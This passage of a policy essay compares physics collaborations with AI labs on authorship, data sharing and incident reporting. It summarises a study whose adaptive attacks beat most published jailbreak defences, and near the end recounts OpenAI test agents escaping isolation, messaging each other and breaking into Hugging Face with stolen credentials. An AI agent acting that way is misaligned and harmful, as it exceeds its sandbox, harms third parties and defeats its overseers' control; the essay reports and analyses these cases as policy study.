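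Service work is also demanding. Daniel Williams, who worked on the catalogue of gravitational-wave events, told the magazine that the work "made me work through my summer vacation" and that he once dealt with panicked messages at a wedding. Elise Sänger, a doctoral student, has to respond if a new signal arrives during her shift, even in the evening. She admitted that such roles may not seem to help a career immediately, but thought the skills would help later. Both recommended the roles to other young researchers, but they were speaking to their own collaboration's magazine, which was less likely to interview people who regretted taking on such work.

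Despite these complaints, ATLAS (2020) called alphabetical lists "a great strength" of its community. ATLAS tries to recognise individuals in other ways, mainly by choosing who speaks at conferences. It ranks volunteers and people selected by their colleagues together, based on their contributions to the experiment. It also set up a task force on recognition in 2013 and 2014. ATLAS has argued that mid-career and senior physicists need recognition too, because it helps them raise money.

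The argument for listing authors alphabetically is that any other order would reward people for leaving the shared work. If the people who did the final analysis were listed first, a calibration expert would see her colleagues move ahead of her and would soon want to do analysis herself. Managers would also have to settle thousands of arguments about rank. But committees still judge people's contributions when they pick speakers or group leaders, and outsiders can't see how. ATLAS acknowledged this problem in 2020 when it said its appointment process had to become more transparent. An alphabetical list works best when the collaboration also has a fair way to tell outsiders who did what.

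### Merging LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA

Unequal contributions between groups have proved harder to fix. LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA publish papers together, but each has its own rules. The Virgo Collaboration expects each of its groups to contribute "in an identifiable way" to essential work, which is much vaguer than LIGO's seven hours per person. People who sign the same paper can therefore have done quite different amounts of service work.

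In 2024 a committee with one chair from each collaboration, Gianluca Gemme, Patrick Brady and Masaki Ando, proposed merging the three collaborations into an International Gravitational-Wave Observatory Network, or IGWN. The committee had talked to members and polled them. In its slides, *International Gravitational-Wave Observatory Network (IGWN)* (2024), it mentioned "imbalances in the current structure" and said that the collaborations had been unable to support some common activities, such as running their computing infrastructure. IGWN would have one council, one spokesperson, common funds and one set of expectations for every group.

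The committee also proposed two routes to authorship. Members whose work on operations and infrastructure over the previous 12 months exceeded a set level would sign every paper automatically. Anyone else could sign a particular paper by contributing to it, if an executive committee approved. The committee reasoned that automatic authorship should reward work for the organisation, not for individuals.

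This would reverse the positions of the two people in the earlier example if the postdoc did service work and the lecturer only analysed data. The postdoc, who gives LIGO 40% of his time, could sign every paper because the proposal has no 50% test. The lecturer would have to ask to sign each paper separately, even though more than half of her research is for LIGO.

The proposal addresses the main gap in LIGO's present rule, which lets a group assign all its service work to a few people while everyone gets the same reward. It would also create work for the executive committee, which would have to decide for dozens of papers a year whether somebody had contributed enough. Alphabetical lists of all qualified members were meant to avoid that kind of judgment. Groups that specialise in analysis might reasonably object that a detector is of little use if nobody interprets its data.

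IGWN's September draft bylaws (2024) were more cautious about individuals. They offered automatic authorship for "substantial contributions to enabling the IGWN program" but set no numerical threshold, and the schedule for updating the author list was still blank. The rules for groups were firmer, requiring minimum levels of both essential work and members' time. An official of each university or laboratory, such as a head of department, would have to sign the group's agreement and would be told if the group's work was unsatisfactory. LIGO's present agreements need only the signatures of the group's leader and LIGO's directorate, so a university may not know that its physicists have fallen behind.

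The merger has taken longer than the committee hoped. Its slides gave February 2025 as an example of when IGWN might form. According to IGWN, a provisional board began work in January 2025, but it then planned to invite groups in early 2026 and have the network fully running in early 2027. In March 2026 LIGO's spokespeople wrote in the magazine that the details "continue to be hammered out", and acknowledged that the change was causing uncertainty "and even anxiety". They described an observing run planned for that autumn as a test of how the three communities would work together.

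The computing groups have moved faster and already try to develop software only under the common name, according to IGWN's documentation. But the LIGO Scientific Collaboration issued the latest version of its own rules in September 2026 (Freise, Tanner and colleagues, 2026, *Policies and Procedures of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration*). The old structure was evidently still in use, and IGWN had apparently not yet put a common authorship rule into force.

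These physicists already shared their data and papers, and most of them agreed on what was wrong. They still took more than two and a half years to negotiate common duties, probably because many people stood to lose existing rights. AI labs that want a joint research programme would find this easier if they agreed on each member's duties before work starts.

### What AI labs have done together so far

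The Frontier Model Forum funds research mainly through its AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from themselves and several philanthropists, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and investor Jaan Tallinn. It pays independent researchers at universities, non-profits and start-ups, and its first priority was new ways to test models for dangerous abilities. The Forum announced the latest grantees in December 2025.

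The companies and philanthropists paid, and outsiders did the research and got credit as authors. One advantage is that a company does not write the study of its own model. But the fund works like a small funding agency and does not bring rival labs' researchers together. The results are mostly public, so a lab that gives nothing can read them too. In June 2026 the forum still put its total for research at more than $10 million, which suggests that members have not felt much pressure to give more.

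Researchers from rival labs have also written papers together without any standing arrangement. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 others, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should preserve the ability to check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The two lead authors worked for outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Apollo Research. Most of the other names appear in alphabetical order, as they would at CERN.

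This position paper showed that researchers at competing labs could agree on a technical warning, but it reported no new experiments. The researchers' employers contributed their names and some staff time, and did not have to show one another an unreleased model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published methods for stopping people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. Its 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Most of the methods' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team designed attacks for each method, and against most methods these succeeded more than 90% of the time. The team also drew on a public contest with about 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which human attackers got past every defence.

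The employers again paid mostly through salaries, and the named researchers got the credit. Some of them already knew each other well. Nasr and Carlini had both worked at Google DeepMind before Nasr moved to OpenAI and Carlini to Anthropic. The defences they attacked were already public, so no company had to reveal its secrets. Researchers can evidently organise such a project themselves when they trust each other and the material is public. But nobody has to maintain the attack software afterwards or repeat the tests on next year's defences, which is the kind of work physicists reward with authorship.

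### What labs could reserve for contributors

Authorship would be a weaker incentive for AI companies. Their researchers earn high salaries and often own shares, and their managers can see who did the work without consulting an author list. The company also decides whether to publish a paper. Authorship would still matter to academics in a joint project and to company staff who expect to change jobs. A statement of who did what, like the list of contributors by role in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), would probably help them more than a long alphabetical list.

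LIGO's rule for groups would be easier to copy than its rule for authors. If each lab owed seven hours of shared work a week for every researcher it placed in a joint programme, a lab with 20 researchers there would owe 140 hours a week, or four full-time staff. They could maintain tests, repeat other labs' experiments and document software. A panel would have to review their work, since a lab could otherwise fill its quota with the people it could most easily spare.

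The programme would also need something to withhold from labs that did not do their share, such as a vote on technical standards. Companies would value this vote because the wording of a test can affect how much it costs to release a new model. SAFA could let a lab vote on a standard only if the lab had helped to develop or maintain the tests behind it. The richest labs might then do the most work and write rules that suit them. Giving each qualifying lab one vote, whatever its size, would limit this, as it does on the ATLAS board. Labs that could not yet afford to contribute should at least be able to comment.

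Computing power would appeal less to the companies than to their safety researchers, who compete with product teams for it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on how to control superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. If the labs paid for a shared pool of computing power that no single employer could take back, researchers could earn time on it by doing service work. Academics and smaller labs would benefit most, and a large company might see little reason to pay for a pool that its managers could not control.

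Access to shared test suites is probably the best reward, because there are already good reasons to restrict it. Once the questions become public, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little. A test of dangerous biological knowledge could also help people who want to cause harm. The programme could give labs that maintain the tests detailed results on their own unreleased models, including which kinds of question a model answered and how its score compared with the average. It should still test the models of labs that contribute nothing and give those labs a basic score, since a lab that avoids shared work may also have models that need checking.

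Early access to findings would work for most research. If a joint team found a cheaper way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, contributing labs could have the method and the code three months before everyone else. That could be valuable to a company about to release a product, and the public would have only a short wait. But if the team found a serious flaw that outsiders could exploit in several companies' models, it should tell every affected developer at once, including those that had done none of the work.

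## Who sees the data, and when

Members of the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA gravitational-wave collaborations can study new data as soon as the detectors record it, while everyone else usually waits one to two years. The collaborations publicly announce some facts about each signal within minutes. Members need permission to share other information, such as a colleague's unpublished idea.

### Inside a collaboration

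The LIGO Scientific Collaboration promises all its members "free and equal access" to the detectors' data. A new doctoral student can therefore open the same files as the spokesperson. To extract a result from them, she must join the relevant working group and coordinate with it, so her colleagues will know what she is doing.

The bylaws also require each group to share its data, software, analysis results and hardware designs with the whole collaboration, if they fall within LIGO's research programme. Without this rule, equal access to the data would be much less useful, because a group with the only good program for removing noise could keep it to itself and make discoveries before the others.

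Members must keep unpublished results, plans and designs confidential, and ideas get separate protection. If the student hears over lunch how a colleague hopes to search for a new kind of signal, she may not mention it to an astronomer outside LIGO and its partners without the colleague's explicit permission. If she presents the idea in a talk, she should say whose it was. After she leaves the collaboration, she may not use unpublished data or knowledge she gained through her membership.

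Nobody can easily prove where an idea came from, so these rules depend a good deal on members' honesty. But they give people some reason to discuss an idea before they have worked it out, which is when colleagues can help most.

### Between collaborations

With a single gravitational-wave detector, physicists can hardly tell where in the sky a signal came from. They work out the direction mainly from tiny differences in when the wave reaches detectors in different places. LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA therefore share their data and analyse it jointly under a memorandum of agreement, according to *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the First Part* (2025).

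ATLAS and CMS keep their data and unfinished results from each other so that each can serve as a check on the other. They combined their measurements of the Higgs boson's mass only after each had published its own. The two experiments never record the same collision, so they lose little by working apart. LIGO and Virgo, by contrast, detect the same gravitational waves and need each other's data to understand them.

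AI labs are closer to ATLAS and CMS when they test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and reported the findings on the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. If the companies had agreed beforehand on what to look for, they might have shared the same blind spots.

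When an attacker tries the same trick on several labs, the labs are in the same position as LIGO and Virgo. Each sees one part of a single event, and they can understand it only by pooling their data.

### Alerts first, data later

During an observing run, software searches the incoming data for signals. When it finds a likely one, the collaborations send a public alert with a rough position in the sky and an estimate of how often noise alone would produce such a signal. Astronomers need the alert quickly because the light from two colliding neutron stars can fade within days. Until 2019 the collaborations sent alerts only to astronomers who had signed an agreement to keep them confidential.

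The alerts are provisional. The detectors picked up about 250 candidate signals in real time between May 2023 and November 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run*. When physicists analysed the first of the run's three segments thoroughly, they found 128 significant events, around 50% more than they had announced at the time.

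Strain data, the full record of how much the detectors' arms stretched, comes out much later. The first segment ended in January 2024, and the collaborations released its data in August 2025 with the new catalogue of events, as EGO's *GWTC-4.0* (2025) reports. Outsiders had waited 27 months for that segment's oldest data and 19 months for its newest. Data from April 2024 to January 2025 followed in May 2026, according to The Brief's *What 10 months of gravitational-wave data reveal about the cosmos* (2026).

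*Strain data release schedule for O4 and future runs* (Fairhurst, Shawhan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simpler schedule for the next run, which should start in early 2028. Each 12-month block of data will become public 24 months after the block began, so a signal will stay private for two years if it arrives on the first day of a block and for one year if it arrives on the last. Because the release date is fixed in advance, members cannot easily delay a release when their own analysis is late. LIGO shares its data partly to follow the policies of its funder, the US National Science Foundation.

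Particle physicists wait longer. The four main LHC collaborations unanimously endorsed an open data policy that CERN (2020) announced in December of that year. It divides data into four levels:

- Level 1 is published results, with the numbers behind them.
- Level 2 is simplified data for teaching and outreach.
- Level 3 is the processed collision data that physicists use for research, with the software to analyse it.
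- Level 4 is the raw output of the detector.

The experiments already released data at levels 1 and 2, and they agreed that outsiders could do nothing useful with level 4. They spent about a year negotiating, almost entirely over level 3. They agreed to start releasing level 3 data about five years after collection and to aim to make all of it public by the time an experiment closes.

The five years run from the end of a data-taking period (Carrera, 2021, *LHC experiments and their Open Data*), so some of the data is more than five years old when it is released. ATLAS's first large release of research data, in July 2024, contained collisions from 2015 and 2016. In the policy, CERN (2020) called sharing a "moral and fiduciary responsibility" to its member states and the wider scientific community, but added that outsiders can make good use of the data only if someone pays for continued support.

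### What exclusive use buys and what it costs

The gravitational-wave collaborations need about 18 months to run their basic analyses, according to Virgo's *Data Open Access*. Exclusive use of the data also protects the system in which members earn authorship by doing service work. If the data were public immediately, a physicist could skip the night shifts, download the files and publish before the people who had kept the detector running.

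The delay also gives a collaboration time to find its mistakes. In April 2011 somebody anonymously posted the summary of an internal ATLAS note in the comments of *Not Even Wrong*, a blog by the mathematician Peter Woit. A few ATLAS members had written that they saw signs of a particle, possibly the Higgs boson, with a mass of about 115 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle mass). It seemed to appear about thirty times as often as theory predicted. Newspapers reported the claim, and CERN had to explain that ATLAS had not reviewed the note. In May ATLAS published an analysis that included more data, and the excess was gone. Physicists found the Higgs boson a year later, at about 125 GeV.

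The leak caused a few weeks of false excitement and some embarrassment, but no lasting damage. It is a better argument for a short period of confidentiality than for a long one, because ATLAS needed only weeks to show that the claim was wrong.

Long waits before data is released can also delay discoveries, because outsiders can find things that the members missed. Virgo reports that dozens of outside teams have used the public data. In 2019 Tejaswi Venumadhav and colleagues, working outside the collaborations, reported six candidate black hole mergers that the collaborations' own catalogue had not included. They found them in data from LIGO's second run, which had ended in August 2017.

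### What AI labs could share, and with whom

If a LIGO file leaks, a member may lose a discovery to a rival, but nobody gets hurt. The harm also fades once the collaboration has published, so physicists can release data on a fixed schedule. A leak from an AI lab can be much worse, and some of the harm can last, since detailed instructions for making a pathogen will be as dangerous in five years as they are today.

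The labs would therefore have to sort their material by how much it helps others with safety and how much damage a leak would do. The table shows one possible way to do this.

| Material | Safety value to other labs | Harm from a leak | Possible access | Nearest practice in physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall test results | Show whether a weakness is common | Mostly embarrassment and lost sales | Public when the model is released | Alerts and level 1 data |
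| Test prompts | Let others repeat the test exactly | Developers can train on them; a few could help attackers | Participating labs; harmless ones public once replaced | Strain data, released after a delay |
| Transcripts of tests | Show how and why a model failed | Reveal how to attack the model | Named researchers; edited samples public after a fix | Members' access through a working group |
| Use of an unreleased model | Lets others run tests its developer did not think of | Rivals learn what it can do; a user could misuse it | A few approved testers, for a limited time | Confidential alerts to partner astronomers before 2019 |
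| Model weights | Let researchers study how the model works inside | Anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards | Visiting researchers, on the owner's computers | Work on the detector at CERN |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. CERN's experiments hold back their raw collision data because it is nearly useless to outsiders, while AI labs would hold back weights because outsiders could use them. Once weights leak, the company cannot get them back. A physicist who needs the ATLAS detector travels to CERN, and an outside researcher who needs a model's weights could likewise work with them at the company and take home only her results.

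Companies already restrict the use of some models in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A joint programme could add testers from rival labs, perhaps with a promise not to share what they learn with colleagues who build products.

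For most rows in the table, an event would be a better trigger for release than a date. A lab could publish a transcript once it had fixed the flaw shown in it, or a set of prompts once it had replaced them. The lab should still set a date for reviewing whatever remains secret. Otherwise, it could put off an embarrassing release forever by saying the fix was not ready.

LIGO's duty to share everything could also work between companies if they defined the joint programme narrowly. Each lab would share all the tests, software and results it produced for the programme, and keep its trade secrets out of it.

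Giving all members equal access would be riskier for AI labs than for physicists. LIGO's detectors recorded their first gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, and about a thousand people were supposed to keep it secret. On 25 September the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who was not a member, mentioned a rumour of the detection on Twitter. Confidentiality rules are good enough to protect a discovery until its authors have checked it, but a dangerous test result should go to far fewer people.

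### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic handled three sets of cryptography findings in 2026 and released a different amount of each. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) openly describes two attacks that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model helped to find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

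In November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Before publishing, it showed the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) described findings that were more sensitive because they concerned cryptography that protects the internet today. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, the newer codes meant to resist quantum computers.

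They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also tightened security around their most capable models and promised safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, they and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The talks began in the summer, and a small circle kept them secret for months, far better than LIGO had kept its first detection secret.

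The public received advice about the problem before learning who had found it. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not describe any of these as broken. An engineer can follow such advice without knowing how an attack works, much as an astronomer can point a telescope without LIGO's full data.

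But the partial disclosure also left people guessing. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the government's warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research, and the companies clarified this only three days later. Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) that experts had to explain they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, and the week's warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). If the companies and the government had explained in a short joint notice on the first day which research was not involved, they could have prevented some of this without helping an attacker.

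Outsiders also have to take the December findings on trust. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that when somebody publishes a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, anyone can run the code to check whether it works. Nobody can do that with these findings, except perhaps the officials who have seen them.

Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing their methods, and a good date is hard to choose. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Even then publication could do harm, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA. The companies could still promise to review the decision every year and let outside cryptographers advise on it.

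### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, not just restrict its publication, partly because officials feared that China could steal it.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a slowdown the day before the joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers must disclose dangerous findings carefully, particularly when others need time to assess them and fix their systems. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have spent decades trying and failing to break it. We also can't assume that mathematical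 discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and adversaries can still make the same discoveries if legitimate researchers slow down.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. But the joint statement partly supports her argument, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third capable lab could too. Her argument is less convincing about theft, because a finished attack is easier to steal than to discover, and a lab that pauses has less to steal. The labs can reduce this risk by keeping the work in a small, well-guarded team, but this protection depends on security that outsiders cannot inspect.

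*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work in this area by 7 December. The NSA was considering whether to demand a first look at new findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency was also considering limits on how far commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

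Giving the government a first look would fit Goldwasser's distinction if the agency had to respond by a deadline. Requiring clearances would be harder to reconcile with it, because the United States rarely grants them to foreigners and the requirement would exclude many of the academic cryptographers best able to tell whether an attack works. The government could instead approve a small international panel to examine the most sensitive findings, as Anthropic's outside reviewers did with the lattice results.

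## Reporting faults and incidents

Physics collaborations keep unpublished results confidential, but they want every member to hear about a detector fault as soon as possible. A physicist who doesn't know that a sensor was failing may mistake its noise for a new particle. In 2011 a loose cable led the OPERA experiment in Italy to report neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. AI companies have similar reasons to tell one another about failures, but they have had less practice, and what they admit may be used against them in court.

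### Logbooks and flags

The people on shift in a detector's control room keep an electronic logbook that their colleagues can read and search. An operator might record that a power supply failed at 3.12 in the morning, that she restarted it and that she phoned a particular expert. She doesn't have to decide whether the failure matters. If a colleague finds a strange signal in data from that night three months later, he can look up what else was happening when it was recorded. LIGO lets anyone read its detectors' logbooks on the web.

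ATLAS uses such observations to decide which data its members may use. It divides its data into blocks of about a minute. Soon after each run, specialists in each detector system compare a sample of the new data with what the system normally produces. If part of a calorimeter was noisy for 20 minutes, they enter a "defect" in a shared database, with its start and end times. A serious defect removes those blocks from the list of good data from which physicists start their analyses. If the specialists later find a way to correct for the noise, they withdraw the defect and the data become usable again. ATLAS judged 95.6% of the proton collisions it recorded from 2015 to 2018 good enough for physics.

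Everyone uses the same list, so a physicist hoping for a discovery can't quietly drop the minutes of data that spoil her result. The shared list also makes admitting a fault fairly ordinary, since every detector system eventually appears in the database.

LIGO flags bad data second by second and publishes the flags with the data. But automatic checks can also hide real signals. In August 2017, a burst of noise hit the Louisiana detector as gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars were passing through it, and the software disregarded that detector's data. Physicists then inspected the data, saw the signal before and after the noise, and removed the noise.

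### The LHC accident of September 2008

The worst failure at the LHC damaged the accelerator on 19 September 2008, nine days after protons first went round the ring, while engineers were testing the magnets in one of its eight sectors. The magnets carry very large currents without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them within two degrees of absolute zero. The connections between them must also have almost no resistance.

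According to CERN (2008), the engineers were raising the current by 10 amperes a second when, at about 9,000 amperes, one connection developed electrical resistance. The power supply shut down. Within a second, an electric arc had burned through the helium enclosure, and helium poured into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. Relief discs opened but could not release the helium fast enough. The pressure pushed some magnets off their supports and tore others from their anchors in the concrete floor.

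CERN announced the leak the next day and named a faulty connection as the likely cause. Investigators had to let the sector warm up for weeks before opening it. CERN published its first analysis on 16 October, less than a month after the accident, and a fuller one on 5 December.

According to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), investigators opened 66 consecutive connections, measured and photographed them, and compared the results with computer simulations. An electrical arc had destroyed the connection that failed, so they made faulty ones in the laboratory by deliberately breaking the assembly procedure. These behaved much as the original must have. CERN still warned that the precise origin of the fault would "always remain speculative".

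The first analysis was too optimistic. In October CERN expected to repair at most 29 magnets, although it warned that it might have to remove others for cleaning. By December it was removing 53 from the tunnel and planned to rebuild 39 of them. The first analysis also said that the safety systems had "performed as expected", although it described relief discs that could not cope with the leak. In December CERN acknowledged that the discs' designers had planned for a much smaller one. Even so, an early account that CERN later corrected was better for its staff and the waiting physicists than three months of silence.

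CERN's task force, led by the engineer Philippe Lebrun, also found a warning in the machine's records. Four days before the accident, during a test at 7,000 amperes, part of the sector had warmed by about four hundredths of a degree. The task force worked out from this that a connection there had several hundred times the resistance it should have had. Nobody had been checking the readings for that pattern.

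CERN then looked for the same fault everywhere else. It found no other bad connections between magnets, but it found two inside magnets that manufacturers had delivered. Engineers designed a permanent warning system for the whole ring, with about 2,000 new electronic crates and 160 kilometres of cable. They also planned to enlarge the openings for escaping helium, eventually by a factor of 40, and to strengthen the anchors of the most exposed magnets.

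CERN had said in October that the accident put nobody at risk. In January 2009 its Director-General nevertheless asked a second task force to examine the safety of people underground. The task force gave its findings in *Task Force Report, Safety of Personnel in LHC underground areas* (Delille, Evrard and colleagues, 2009), and a committee from outside the task force reviewed them in *Report of the External Advisory Committee* (Hoppe, Manzlak and colleagues, 2009).

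CERN planned to restart the LHC in the summer of 2009, according to CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009), but the repairs took longer than expected and the protons did not return until November. CERN then ran the machine at little more than half its design energy until 2013, when engineers began to reinforce more than 10,000 connections. The inquiry therefore affected how CERN used the LHC for years, even though investigators could never examine the part that had failed.

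### What Frontier Model Forum members tell one another

AI companies have a more private arrangement, the Frontier Model Forum's channel for warnings. It rests on a voluntary agreement that all the forum's members had signed by 28 March 2025, and the forum has since described it in a series of short documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories of information that members may share:

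- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that the model breaks its own rules.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including who may be behind them and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

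Only member companies may receive the information. They may use it for nine purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). If Google warns that its new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, Microsoft may therefore use the warning to test its own model but not to plan a competing product. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It has published summaries of these terms but not the agreement itself, so outsiders can't see what happens to a company that misuses a rival's warning or never sends one of its own.

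In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had helped them make their models safer. It also reported that the forum had used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve good or harmful ends. The forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies next.

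The update may be accurate, but it contains no numbers and describes no particular case. A reader can't tell how many warnings the six companies exchanged, whether one company sent most of them, or how long the others took to fix the problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, said the details of the agreement's implementation were unclear. The forum could publish how many warnings members sent in each category, and how many recipients confirmed a fix within 30 days, without revealing any jailbreaks. ATLAS's figure of 95.6% shows outsiders that the collaboration keeps count, though it reveals little about any one faulty sensor.

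In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about rivals, particularly in China, that copied their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer collects huge numbers of answers from a strong model and trains its own model on them. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, so the companies can reasonably call distillation a safety threat. But it also takes customers from them, and a company loses nothing by telling its competitors that somebody is copying all of them. Sharing this information is therefore weak evidence that they would report an embarrassing failure of their own.

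### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published in May 2026, separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone badly wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a legal definition. Incident response means stopping the damage, repairing the systems and finding the cause.

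Confusing warnings, incident reports and emergency response can do harm. A company that learns of a new jailbreak should be able to warn others within hours, even if it doesn't yet understand why the jailbreak works. A regulator needs a fuller account and can usually wait longer for it. Shutting down an attack requires staff who are available at any hour, which neither a warning nor a report provides.

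Governments now require AI companies to make some reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to notify an authority if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and then update it every four weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. They must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. China has required reports of unlawful AI-generated content since 2023,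 but those rules deal mainly with controlling information.

California's law defines critical incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A company could dispute at length whether a near miss qualifies.

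The forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that joining one should not trigger a duty to report to the government because companies would then share less. The forum's members have an interest in this conclusion, since they are the companies that would have to file the reports. Their reasoning is still sound up to a point. An engineer will hesitate to send a half-understood warning to a rival if doing so starts a 72-hour deadline for reporting to the government. But a company should not be able to escape the duty to report by telling its competitors first. Lawmakers could address both problems by starting the deadline when the company has good reason to believe a reportable incident occurred, whether or not it has told anybody else.

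### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But the agents exchanged messages through a shared software store, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

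Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack on 16 July. The company had found that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack and had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was running the system or which model it used. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI discovered its own role, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

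The table also draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's main public account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the software store | OpenAI's security team, which did not yet see the wider pattern |
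| 10–13 July | Agents found Hugging Face credentials and broke in | Hugging Face, which could not identify the attacker |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected | The public, but still without a culprit |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate an attack on its own systems | OpenAI, which had not linked the two attacks |
| 20 July | The companies compared credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
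| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible | The public |

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face's systems, it gave a preliminary account and promised a technical report. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. About a week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the account owners. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had published its own 23-page inquiry, to which OpenAI contributed.

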